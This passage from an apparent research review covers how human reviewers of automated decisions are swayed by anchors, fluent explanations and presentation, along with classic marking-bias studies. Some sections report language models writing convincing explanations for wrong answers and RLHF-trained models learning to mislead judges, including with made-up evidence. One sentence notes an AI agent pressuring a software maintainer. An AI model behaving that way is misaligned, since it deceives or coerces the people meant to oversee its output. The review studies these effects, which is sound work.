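Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because reviewers can raise it by letting rare errors through, as in the signal detection example. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work so that one group judges the suggestions and another corrects those the first group rejects.

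Participants' general attitude to AI mattered more than how the task was set up. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier, as part of what looked like a separate study. Those favourable to AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall than sceptics, although sceptics also rejected more good suggestions. The Greek results tend to support this, since the extra deference to a harsh algorithm was clearest among teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology. Those differences between groups are uncertain, though, because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

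Whether the machine's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no measurable difference to how readily people accepted later ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, but the amount was small and few people could win it.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors that resembled a typing mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions at the bottom of the screen. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't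 tell how many of these mistakes came from deference to the suggestions and how many from not understanding the task.

Beck and colleagues point out that a process like this may end up favouring companies whose reports are unclear or misleading. They mean this as an unintended effect, and they did not look for companies that had exploited it. But the gap between 82% and 31% is roughly how much a company could improve its chance of getting a flattering wrong figure past a reviewer by hiding it behind a definition rather than a typing error.

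### Checking that raises confidence in a wrong answer

Participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent under a minute on a typical table. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people more time, better pay and access to outside sources, all of which might help reviewers reject wrong advice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Beck and colleagues had written the errors in their experiment themselves, but this study used a language model's own answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

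In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they made a guess, questioned a chatbot for several minutes and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the answer the chatbot gave when the researchers asked it directly.

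Each person faced exactly one question on which the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. People gave the right answer in 72 of them, while random guessing would have produced about 96 right answers. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had simply switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had drawn contradictions out of it or pieced together the right answer from its replies, so active checking corrected about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers. People who had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers did better on the questions it got wrong, but they did no better overall, and the researchers had not planned that comparison.

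In the second, much more demanding study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They stated how confident they were in each option, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, while recording their screens. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and experts judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

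Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the later participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, up to $675 in total.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. In the paper's Lojban example, someone might confirm that a phrase means "at the funeral" and trust the whole translation a little more, even though the two options differ only in the word for crying.

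A less psychological explanation is that a question that misleads GPT-4 may well mislead someone searching the web too, because the same plausible but wrong sources turn up. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they research the questions without seeing GPT-4's view. Ten people in the study worked without AI and averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. But the study did not assign them at random, and ten people are too few to say much.

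The two groups differed in the spread of their scores. Two of the ten people without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with it, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. The scores of those with AI help clustered around the 75% that GPT-4 itself achieved. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, seeing the machine's answer first raises weak reviewers to its level and lowers strong ones to it. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch what the machine misses depends mainly on the strong ones.

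### Experts doing their own work

Sceptics of automation bias point out that many of these participants were lay people answering questions outside their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that help people analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence for it came largely from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly and were judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly.

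The argument is plausible, but counting studies is a crude way to test it. A small experiment can miss a real effect, and experiments with experts tend to be small because experts are expensive. The tasks also differed. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, which is harder than checking a present fact and gives even a conscientious person more reason to rely on the machine.

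Experts have also followed planted errors on tasks close to their own work. The Greek teachers, who had about 20 years' experience on average, were marking schoolwork, and Qazi's physicians were making diagnoses. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), is an even clearer case. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

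Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms. As with the physicians' results, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so part of the gap comes from losing the help of right advice rather than from being misled.

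A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy below it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026). The same review cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. Together with the radiology results, these findings suggest that Ziadeh and Knoche are right that expertise reduces agreement with wrong advice, and that studies of crowd workers overstate the problem, but they don't suggest that experts are safe.

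An older study suggests that experts may be better at catching some errors than others. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 American clinicians to find every term in medical notes that referred to a condition, drug or procedure and match it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. This takes expertise, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. The researchers controlled how much help the software gave and how accurate it was.

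When the software offered a list of possible entries, the clinicians were good at noticing that the right one was missing and searching for it themselves. They did this less reliably when they had reason to expect the right entry on the list, and sometimes settled for a poor match. When the software had already filled in some of the terms, they were fairly good at correcting wrong entries but added fewer terms of their own, so they made more errors of omission. In exit surveys they described themselves as thorough and reported no change in how they had worked. Clinicians' earlier performance on the task did not predict who would rely too much on the software.

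Experiments in which participants only accept or reject a suggestion can't show whether people notice what the machine has missed. The teachers were given a mark and the radiologists a rating, so they always knew where to look. A content reviewer whose software misses an abusive post, or a doctor whose software misses a second illness, has no suggestion about it to accept or reject.

### Stakes, error rates and practice

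These participants' decisions didn't affect anyone's grade or treatment. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they could also make overriding the machine feel riskier, as the model of blame predicts. Cash bonuses did little in these experiments, but they test only the first possibility, because a participant who loses a bonus doesn't have to explain the decision to a parent, a patient's family or a court.

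The cases are also tidier than real ones. Most randomised studies of AI help with diagnosis have used fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). With a written case, a doctor who finds a suggestion odd can't ask another question or order a test, as they could in a consultation. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measuring trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fails to show when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might ignore the suggested diagnosis and still benefit from a reminder to check for something else.

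The machines in these experiments were also wrong so often that an organisation would probably not keep them. The machine was wrong in every case the teachers saw, in four of the seven that Beck and colleagues scored, in half of those given to Qazi's second group and in 30% of the radiologists' later mammograms. Experimenters plant this many errors because rare ones are very expensive to study. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time, a participant who reviews 50 cases has a 36% chance of never seeing an error.

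High error rates could distort the results in either direction. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the same reviewers might do worse with a machine that is nearly always right. But apparent bias in the laboratory could also be a sensible habit carried over from work with a more reliable machine. The teachers had no record of the algorithm's accuracy and only one mark to judge.

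Practice is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. A teacher who uses the same software for a year may learn that it marks unusual answers too low, if somebody tells them when a mark is wrong. Without that feedback, the teacher may only get faster. The clinicians who marked up medical notes worked for about eight hours each, which is long for an experiment but only about one day of an ordinary job.

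Test cases mixed into routine work, like the mammograms that Evans and colleagues added to radiologists' ordinary work, could fill much of this gap. A hospital or examination board could add made-up cases with wrong machine recommendations, at a rate close to the machine's real error rate. It would also need to add the same cases without a recommendation, to find out how many of the errors its reviewers would have made anyway.

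## Experiments on anchors, wording and explanations that sway reviewers

These experiments test whether presentation alone can sway a reviewer. They keep the case the same and change only what comes with it, such as a suggested number or a paragraph of reasons, so the merits of the case can't explain any difference in decisions. Planting an error, by contrast, changes whether the machine is right. The results matter to anyone who supplies the number or writes the reasons, including lawyers, applicants and the companies that design reviewers' screens.

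### Numbers that carry no information

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies in which legal professionals moved their sentences towards a number that carried no information. The researchers gave them a criminal case and varied the sentence demanded. In the first study, the demand came from a journalist, an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants that the prosecutor's demand was random. In the third, participants produced the demand themselves by throwing dice. The number had to be uninformative because a judge may be right to move towards a prosecutor's real demand, since the prosecutor knows the case and what courts usually impose.

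The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always added up to three or nine. Participants first said whether a shoplifter's sentence should be higher or lower than that many months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled nine gave about 7.8 months on average, roughly two and a half months more than the 5.3 or so given by those who rolled three.

Participants judged written cases, with no defendant present and no possibility of appeal. They also had to compare their own view with the number, which seems to matter. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many kinds of judgement, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who sees a high number gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who see a low one. The effect remained large after the researchers allowed for journals' tendency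 to publish positive results. But it was smaller, and perhaps absent, when people saw a number without being asked to compare it with anything.

A reviewer who must confirm or change a proposed mark has to compare their own judgment with it, so the mark should influence them more than a figure that merely appears in the file. The average effect across studies is a poor guide to how much more, because the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

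In law, the side that names a figure first has an advantage. In a 2021 meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. Palo Alto University quotes their advice that a demand should be high "but not absurdly high". A defendant who answers with a low figure cancels only a little of the first number's effect. Legal limits on damages also act as anchors, so a limit meant for the largest awards could raise small ones.

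With automated decisions, whoever sets the software's proposed figure chooses the first number the reviewer sees. The claimant's own figure comes later, if the reviewer sees it at all. An insurer that wanted to pay less could therefore have its software propose low settlements and still leave every decision to a human reviewer. But the legal experiments used demands from people, and the Greek teachers deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague only when the mark was too harsh, so the effect may not be the same size when software proposes the figure.

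### Written reasons for a recommendation

Explanations might guard against this, because a reviewer who can read the software's reasons should be better able to spot its mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds entrepreneurs working on social problems, during the first round of its 2024 challenge on global health equity. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, judged 48 real proposals against a checklist and decided which should advance. Some worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject each proposal, either on its own or with a written rationale.

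GPT-4 generated both the recommendation and the rationale by producing likely text, so the rationale could sound sensible even if the recommendation was poor. The rationale was not a record of how the model had reached its recommendation.

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of judgement, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave written reasons. The reasons made no difference when it recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on factual grounds. Experts and non-experts reacted alike.

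In a second paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same team analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the later version, puts agreement at roughly 75% in both AI groups and 54% among screeners who worked alone. They never saw a recommendation, so 54% is how often a screener and GPT-4 would have agreed anyway. By that comparison, seeing the recommendation accounts for about 21 of the 75 percentage points.

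The proposals had no known correct verdicts, so the researchers used those of four independent experts to judge whether the extra agreement was a mistake. By that benchmark, recommendations improved the screeners' decisions only when they came without reasons, according to the abstract of a November 2026 talk hosted by TECHNIS, an innovation research group. Screeners who read reasons advanced fewer weak proposals, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced.

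The 2025 paper reported a less negative result for the reasons. Both AI groups did better than people working alone, and the reasons added no further benefit. Both versions support the finding that reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI without making them more accurate. It is less certain whether the reasons cancelled the whole benefit of the AI. A different panel of four experts might also have picked different winners.

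Screeners may be easier to persuade to reject a proposal than to approve one, because a funder seldom learns that a rejected proposal would have succeeded. In the model of blame, a screener who follows a wrong recommendation to reject therefore loses very little. According to the later version of the paper, as quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the reasons given for recommendations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly departs from wrong advice.

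The team also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. Those who clicked more while considering a rejection on factual grounds overrode it more often, especially when the rejection came with reasons. Closer reading may expose weak arguments, but screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around to find support for their own view.

### Plain prose and hard selling

The MIT Solve experiment used only one kind of GPT-4 rationale. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanation was. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI prediction. One group saw nothing else, and the other three also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.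 After each of 20 decisions they learned whether they had been right.

The neutral explanation raised reliance on the AI most clearly. The mildly persuasive one seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker, and the extreme one, which used exaggerated language, had less effect. None of them changed accuracy. When the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately, people who read explanations had become more willing to follow the AI, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

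A party trying to sway reviewers would therefore do better with calm prose than with a sales pitch. Calm prose is also harder to object to, because it looks to a manager like an ordinary explanation.

An experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues offers some evidence against fluent explanations, though less than the researchers first claimed. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answers fluently and 37.5% when it only gave its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, reported that the differences between their four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind works best for every task.

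### Why some explanations help

An explanation can make a reviewer's check easier, for example by naming the line in the accounts where a figure came from. But it can also make the machine seem less likely to be wrong, and in the model of effort, that gives the reviewer less reason to check.

Suppose the blame for following a wrong recommendation is 1, an override takes no effort, and a reviewer suspects that 10% of the recommendations are wrong. A check that takes an effort of 0.08 is then worth making. If a fluent explanation lowers the reviewer's suspicion to 5%, the check is no longer worth making. If the explanation also points to the right line and cuts the effort to 0.03, the check is worth making again.

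Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were about equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without doing either. Vasconcelos, one of the researchers interviewed, argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

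This would also explain why GPT-4's reasons made a difference on matters of judgement but not on matters of fact. A screener can check a factual claim against the proposal, but no single line shows whether an idea lacks originality, so the reasons can lower suspicion without making that judgement easier to check. This is an interpretation, because the MIT Solve experiment didn't vary how easy the reasons were to check.

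### Explanations designed to mislead

The explanations so far were meant to support the machine's output, but someone could also write one to hide how the machine works. Suppose software recommends which defendants should get bail and relies partly on race, and race is closely tied to postcode in its data. An explanation that mentions only postcodes and missed court dates might correctly predict almost everything the software recommends. A reviewer who tests the explanation on a few cases will find that it works and will never learn that the software uses race, which they would have objected to.

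Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani studied misleading explanations in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. According to *When AI Persuades* (2026), their work showed that designers can craft explanations that mislead experts, but it used fixed templates that list which factors mattered. A language model can write a different argument for each case. The paper uses the term "adversarial explanation attack" for changing how an explanation frames a prediction without changing the prediction. An auditor who measured only the software's accuracy would miss this attack, because it changes only what the reviewer reads.

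Language models can also write convincing explanations for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers told models to explain incorrect answers, and the explanations made those answers look right to people and to other models. The models often reframed the question or picked out details that suited the answer. The human judges disagreed a good deal, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

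### Answers shaped by approval

In those experiments, somebody told the model to mislead. Training can have a similar result without that instruction. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

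Suppose reviewers approve 90% of right answers, 40% of clumsy wrong ones and 70% of wrong ones with neat supporting evidence. On questions the model can answer, training rewards the right answer. On questions too hard for it, the model can raise its score only by replacing clumsy wrong answers with wrong answers that have neat supporting evidence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice by comparing human judgements of two small language models' output before and after RLHF. In the first task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers ran this task twice, once with a reward learned from careful human judgements of similar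 arguments and once with a reward learned from general chatbot ratings. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

RLHF barely improved the models' answers, but people approved them more often. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often they misjudged answers overall.

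| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The reading questions had only two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. In the first row, people with the trained model's help were wrong more than half the time.

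The reviewers put in at least as much effort with the trained model, but its output had changed. Readers used their full three minutes with either version, and student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more believable evidence, some of it made up. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, and some of those programs passed every test the students wrote.

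The programming result is open to the objection that the training reward built it in. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, which would naturally teach it to pass simple tests. They reply that this reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The reading task is less open to the objection because its rewards came from human judgements. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

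The models were tiny by current standards, and a few minutes is not long to check a program or a passage of several thousand words, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for today's systems. A rising approval rate can mean that a model has improved or that it has become better at getting approved. A manager might confuse the two, and in this experiment the approval rate alone was not enough to distinguish them.

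### AI against expert persuaders

A model that can argue back may sway a reviewer more than a fixed explanation can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

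The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the task was to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more than the neutral chat.

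The AI seems to have won because of how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The total number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of their partner's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

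This combination is bad for a reviewer with a queue, because someone who submits a case could have an AI attach forty claims to it, more than the reviewer has time to check, and the false claims may help the case as much as the true ones. But the participants were members of the public discussing policy, where an opinion can shift without being mistaken. A reviewer usually has a file to compare the claims with and a standard to apply. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test how case reviewers respond to so many claims.

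When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is a serious limit for election campaigns, but it would do little to help someone whose claim a reviewer had rejected, because the reviewer has to stay persuaded only until the decision takes effect.

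Repeated contact with a system may offer more protection. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that a language model grew less persuasive over a session. People who had resisted its deceptive arguments became much less willing to follow it, which did not happen with human persuaders. A reviewer who works with the same system every day might grow similarly wary, though wariness also leads people to reject good advice.

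### Who would use these methods

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the misleading number or told the AI what to argue. The results show that these methods can sway reviewers, but not that people use them in practice. Evidence of that would have to identify a party who stood to gain, could change what the reviewer saw, and did so to sway the reviewer.

Lawyers come closest to gaming decisions with anchors. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest that lawyers could use the findings to decide how much to demand, and lawyers have long opened with large demands. But a lawyer may also ask for a large sum to leave room for bargaining, or because the client believes it is fair. A researcher could compare the same lawyers' demands in similar cases before different judges. If the lawyers asked for more from judges whose awards follow the opening figure closely, that would be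 good evidence of gaming.

Evidence that an organisation used written reasons to sway reviewers would be in its own records. For example, it might attach reasons to recommended rejections but not to recommended approvals. Staff messages could show whether the designers chose this because it made reviewers agree with the recommendations more often, or because they thought people who get bad news deserve reasons.

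Applicants don't control the software, but they can change what they submit, and AI has made that easier. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* starts from a standard idea in economics, that a polished application is informative only if polishing takes a weak candidate more effort than a strong one. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, and the effort of polishing is 0.5 for a strong candidate and 1.5 for a weak one. Only the strong candidate will polish, so the reviewer can reasonably treat polish as a sign of quality. If AI cuts the effort to 0.1 for both, both will polish, and a reviewer who still treats polish as a sign of quality will reward weak candidates for it. Many of those candidates will have used AI only because everyone else does, without thinking about how the reviewer decides.

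AI systems can also try to sway reviewers. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had put pressure on a software maintainer, and that a human reviewer caught it. Successful attempts are less likely to come to light, because a reviewer who has been persuaded has no reason to report anything.

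## What marking studies and records show about examiners

Researchers have studied examiners for more than a century, and candidates have a reason to learn what examiners reward. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a 1912 experiment in which 142 teachers marked copies of the same English paper. Their marks ranged from 50% to 98%.

Most of this research is about people who mark without software. It still matters for automated marking, because the same people review the software's marks, and developers usually train the software on marks people gave.

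### What examiners look at

Some of the variation in marks comes from shortcuts. In 2018, researchers at Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had seven groups of experienced examiners mark biology or English language scripts, then discussed with each group the answers that had received different marks. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues quote an English examiner who said, "I see football, I see band 4 [a level in the mark scheme], straightaway." Another said that, without reading a word, you could see two and a half readable sides in paragraphs and recognise what a 5 out of 8 often looks like. Two examiners agreed that a short, scruffy answer was definitely by a boy.

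These remarks show what examiners notice, but not how often it changes a mark. The examiners made them in meetings after the marking, when some had forgotten the marks they gave, and Morin and colleagues warn that the explanations may be reconstructions. The researchers also chose answers that examiners disagreed about, from scripts whose marks schools had already challenged. The same examiners argued hard over the fairest mark for each answer, even though no candidate would receive that mark.

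Elliott (2017), in *What does a good one look like?*, observed two training meetings for examiners of A-level English, which pupils in England usually take at 18. The examiners treated length, neatly embedded quotations and an "adult" style as signs of a good essay. At one meeting, the principal examiner, who sets the marking standard, brought a short essay, apparently as an example of weak work. The others objected that it wasted no words and that its small handwriting fitted twice as many words as usual on each line, and the group moved it to the top band.

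The examiners corrected the mark through discussion, but partly because they decided the essay was longer than it looked. An examiner working alone at home has nobody to point that out. Elliott did not find that any single feature decided a mark, and examiners went back to the mark scheme to settle the exact number. Style is partly a fair guide, since candidates who write well often argue well, and one of the two papers gave some credit for written expression.

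Biology answers are shorter, so examiners can scan them for expected words, but a candidate who doesn't know the answer can then list everything they remember and hope for a lenient examiner. In one of Morin and colleagues' examples, a candidate gave two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones. Some examiners ignored the wrong features, while others took off a mark for them. Some mark schemes prevent this kind of listing by telling examiners to stop after the second item when the question asks for two.

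### The same words in different handwriting

Researchers can easily test whether examiners use handwriting as a shortcut, because they can copy out the same essay neatly and badly. In 1927 a researcher named James had teachers mark four average compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later they marked them again with the handwriting reversed. The legible versions scored about nine points higher.

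Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined experiments of this type, including nine results on handwriting. On average, the more legible version of the same text scored one standard deviation higher for content quality. If marks follow a bell curve, that would lift an average script above about 84% of the others.

Other features of presentation can add to the effect. Klein, in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print*, gave 53 teachers essays that experts had all marked at 80%. Klein varied the essays' legibility, the writing tool and touches such as colour and underlining, and found that the biases accumulated.

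Meadows and Billington nevertheless conclude that experienced examiners are, on balance, not swayed by handwriting. They cite a study by Massey of A-level English literature examiners, whose marks were unrelated to untidiness, and one by Baird, who found no handwriting bias in A-level chemistry or English literature. Training could explain the difference from Graham and colleagues' experiments, in which the markers were teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students and college instructors. Exam boards train their examiners and give them detailed mark schemes. But Meadows and Billington had only a few studies of working examiners to draw on, and Massey cautioned that other boards' examiners might be less well trained.

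Time pressure may weaken the protection. Brown (2003), in *Legibility and the rating of second language writing*, relays Charney's argument that raters who have to read quickly rely on whatever is easy to see. A teacher reviewing a long queue of machine-marked essays also has to read quickly.

No More Marking, a company that sells a system in which judges compare pairs of essays, reports a case in which a teacher and an AI disagreed about which of two scripts was better. When the teacher looked again, she conceded that poor handwriting had unduly influenced her. The company says that many of the biggest disagreements in its trial had this cause, but it gives no count and has a product to sell.

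Typing essays would remove differences in handwriting but could introduce a bias between typed and handwritten work. Meadows and Billington cite several studies in which markers judged typed scripts more harshly. One possible reason, described by Graham and colleagues, is that markers expect typed work to be polished but give handwritten work the benefit of the doubt. In contrast, *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (2020) reports that raters gave typed transcripts higher scores than the handwritten originals. An exam board that accepts both kinds would have to test its own markers to find out which candidates gain.

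Handwriting can also reveal a candidate's sex, which examiners in Baird's study identified correctly about 75% of the time. It is less clear whether this changes marks, because studies of sex bias in marking have had conflicting results. More generally, *Bias in grading*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that irrelevant information about students had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

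### The script before, and the place in the queue

Exam boards usually tell examiners to judge each script without looking back at the last one, but Morin and colleagues heard English examiners compare scripts anyway. In an experiment that Meadows and Billington describe, student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. In another experiment, by Spear, marking two science reports of contrasting quality was enough to change the mark that practising teachers gave the next one.

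Hughes, Keeling and Tuck tried to remove this contrast effect by warning markers about it, having them sort essays into rough categories before marking, and giving them model essays for comparison. None of these methods eliminated it. The effect was weaker for essays that were clearly good or clearly poor, so it most affects candidates in the middle.

A school could, in principle, exploit this. When Meadows and Billington wrote, the exam board AQA told its examiners to mark one school at a time, as far as possible in order of candidate number, and the schools assigned those numbers. A school might have raised its borderline candidates' marks slightly by numbering them directly after its weakest ones. There is no sign that any school tried this, and the gain would have been hard to predict.

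Position in the queue may affect marks even without a contrast. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) studied grades that teaching staff at a large American university entered between 2014 and 2022. UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), an article from the researchers' own institution, identifies the university as the University of Michigan. The staff used Canvas, which proposes no mark here but shows submissions in alphabetical order of surname unless the grader changes the setting. This default affects whose work a tired grader reads last.

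After removing unsuitable assignments, such as pass/fail tasks, the researchers had about 10 million grades. They compared submissions marked by the same grader and adjusted for students' earlier results and other characteristics. Work marked 51st to 60th scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. That would be 3 points on an assignment marked out of 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite.

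Students with surnames from U to Z had the highest average scores of any group, so weaker work by students late in the alphabet is unlikely to explain the decline. Pei and colleagues also found the decline when graders worked in an order unrelated to surnames. When graders worked backwards from Z to A, the disadvantage moved to students with early surnames. This is the best evidence in the paper that the order itself matters, although these graders chose to work backwards and may have differed from the rest.

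Late submissions could also explain some of the decline, since they may be worse and may be graded last, but the result was similar when the researchers excluded the last 10% of submissions. Graders might also put off difficult work, or return to it and change the grade. The researchers defined a submission's position by the last time its grade changed, so revisited work counts as late. That could create part of the decline, particularly where graders jumped around the list, but it cannot easily explain why the surname pattern reversed when graders worked backwards.

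Marks might also fall because graders get better at spotting mistakes as they go. Pei and colleagues argue against this because students whose work was graded later asked for a regrade more often, even among students with similar scores. But the increase was at most a few requests per thousand submissions. The researchers also identified requests by searching for words such as "regrade" and "score", which is a rough measure of whether a mark was wrong.

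The disadvantage of a late surname is much smaller than the 0.2 figure might suggest, because many classes are small and many graders do not grade in alphabetical order. Pei and colleagues put it at about 0.15 standard deviations in their text, but the scale on their chart stops at 0.02. KQED reported that students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100 compared with those from A to E, which fits the chart better. If the two groups' grades shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations in opposite directions, a gap of 0.6 points would require a standard deviation of only 2 points, which would be very narrow for student coursework.

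Earlier research does not show a consistent downward drift. Meadows and Billington cite a study in which history markers were harsher on the second day than the first, and others in which examiners' severity barely changed over the marking period. In an experiment with 240 online workers, *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) found that the weakest of five items scored lower when they came later, while the strongest scored slightly higher. People may avoid extreme scores until they have seen more of the items. However, five items were too few to tire anyone.

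Students can do little to exploit the grading order. They cannot choose their surnames, and handing work in early would rarely move it up the queue, because Canvas graders sorted work by submission time in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

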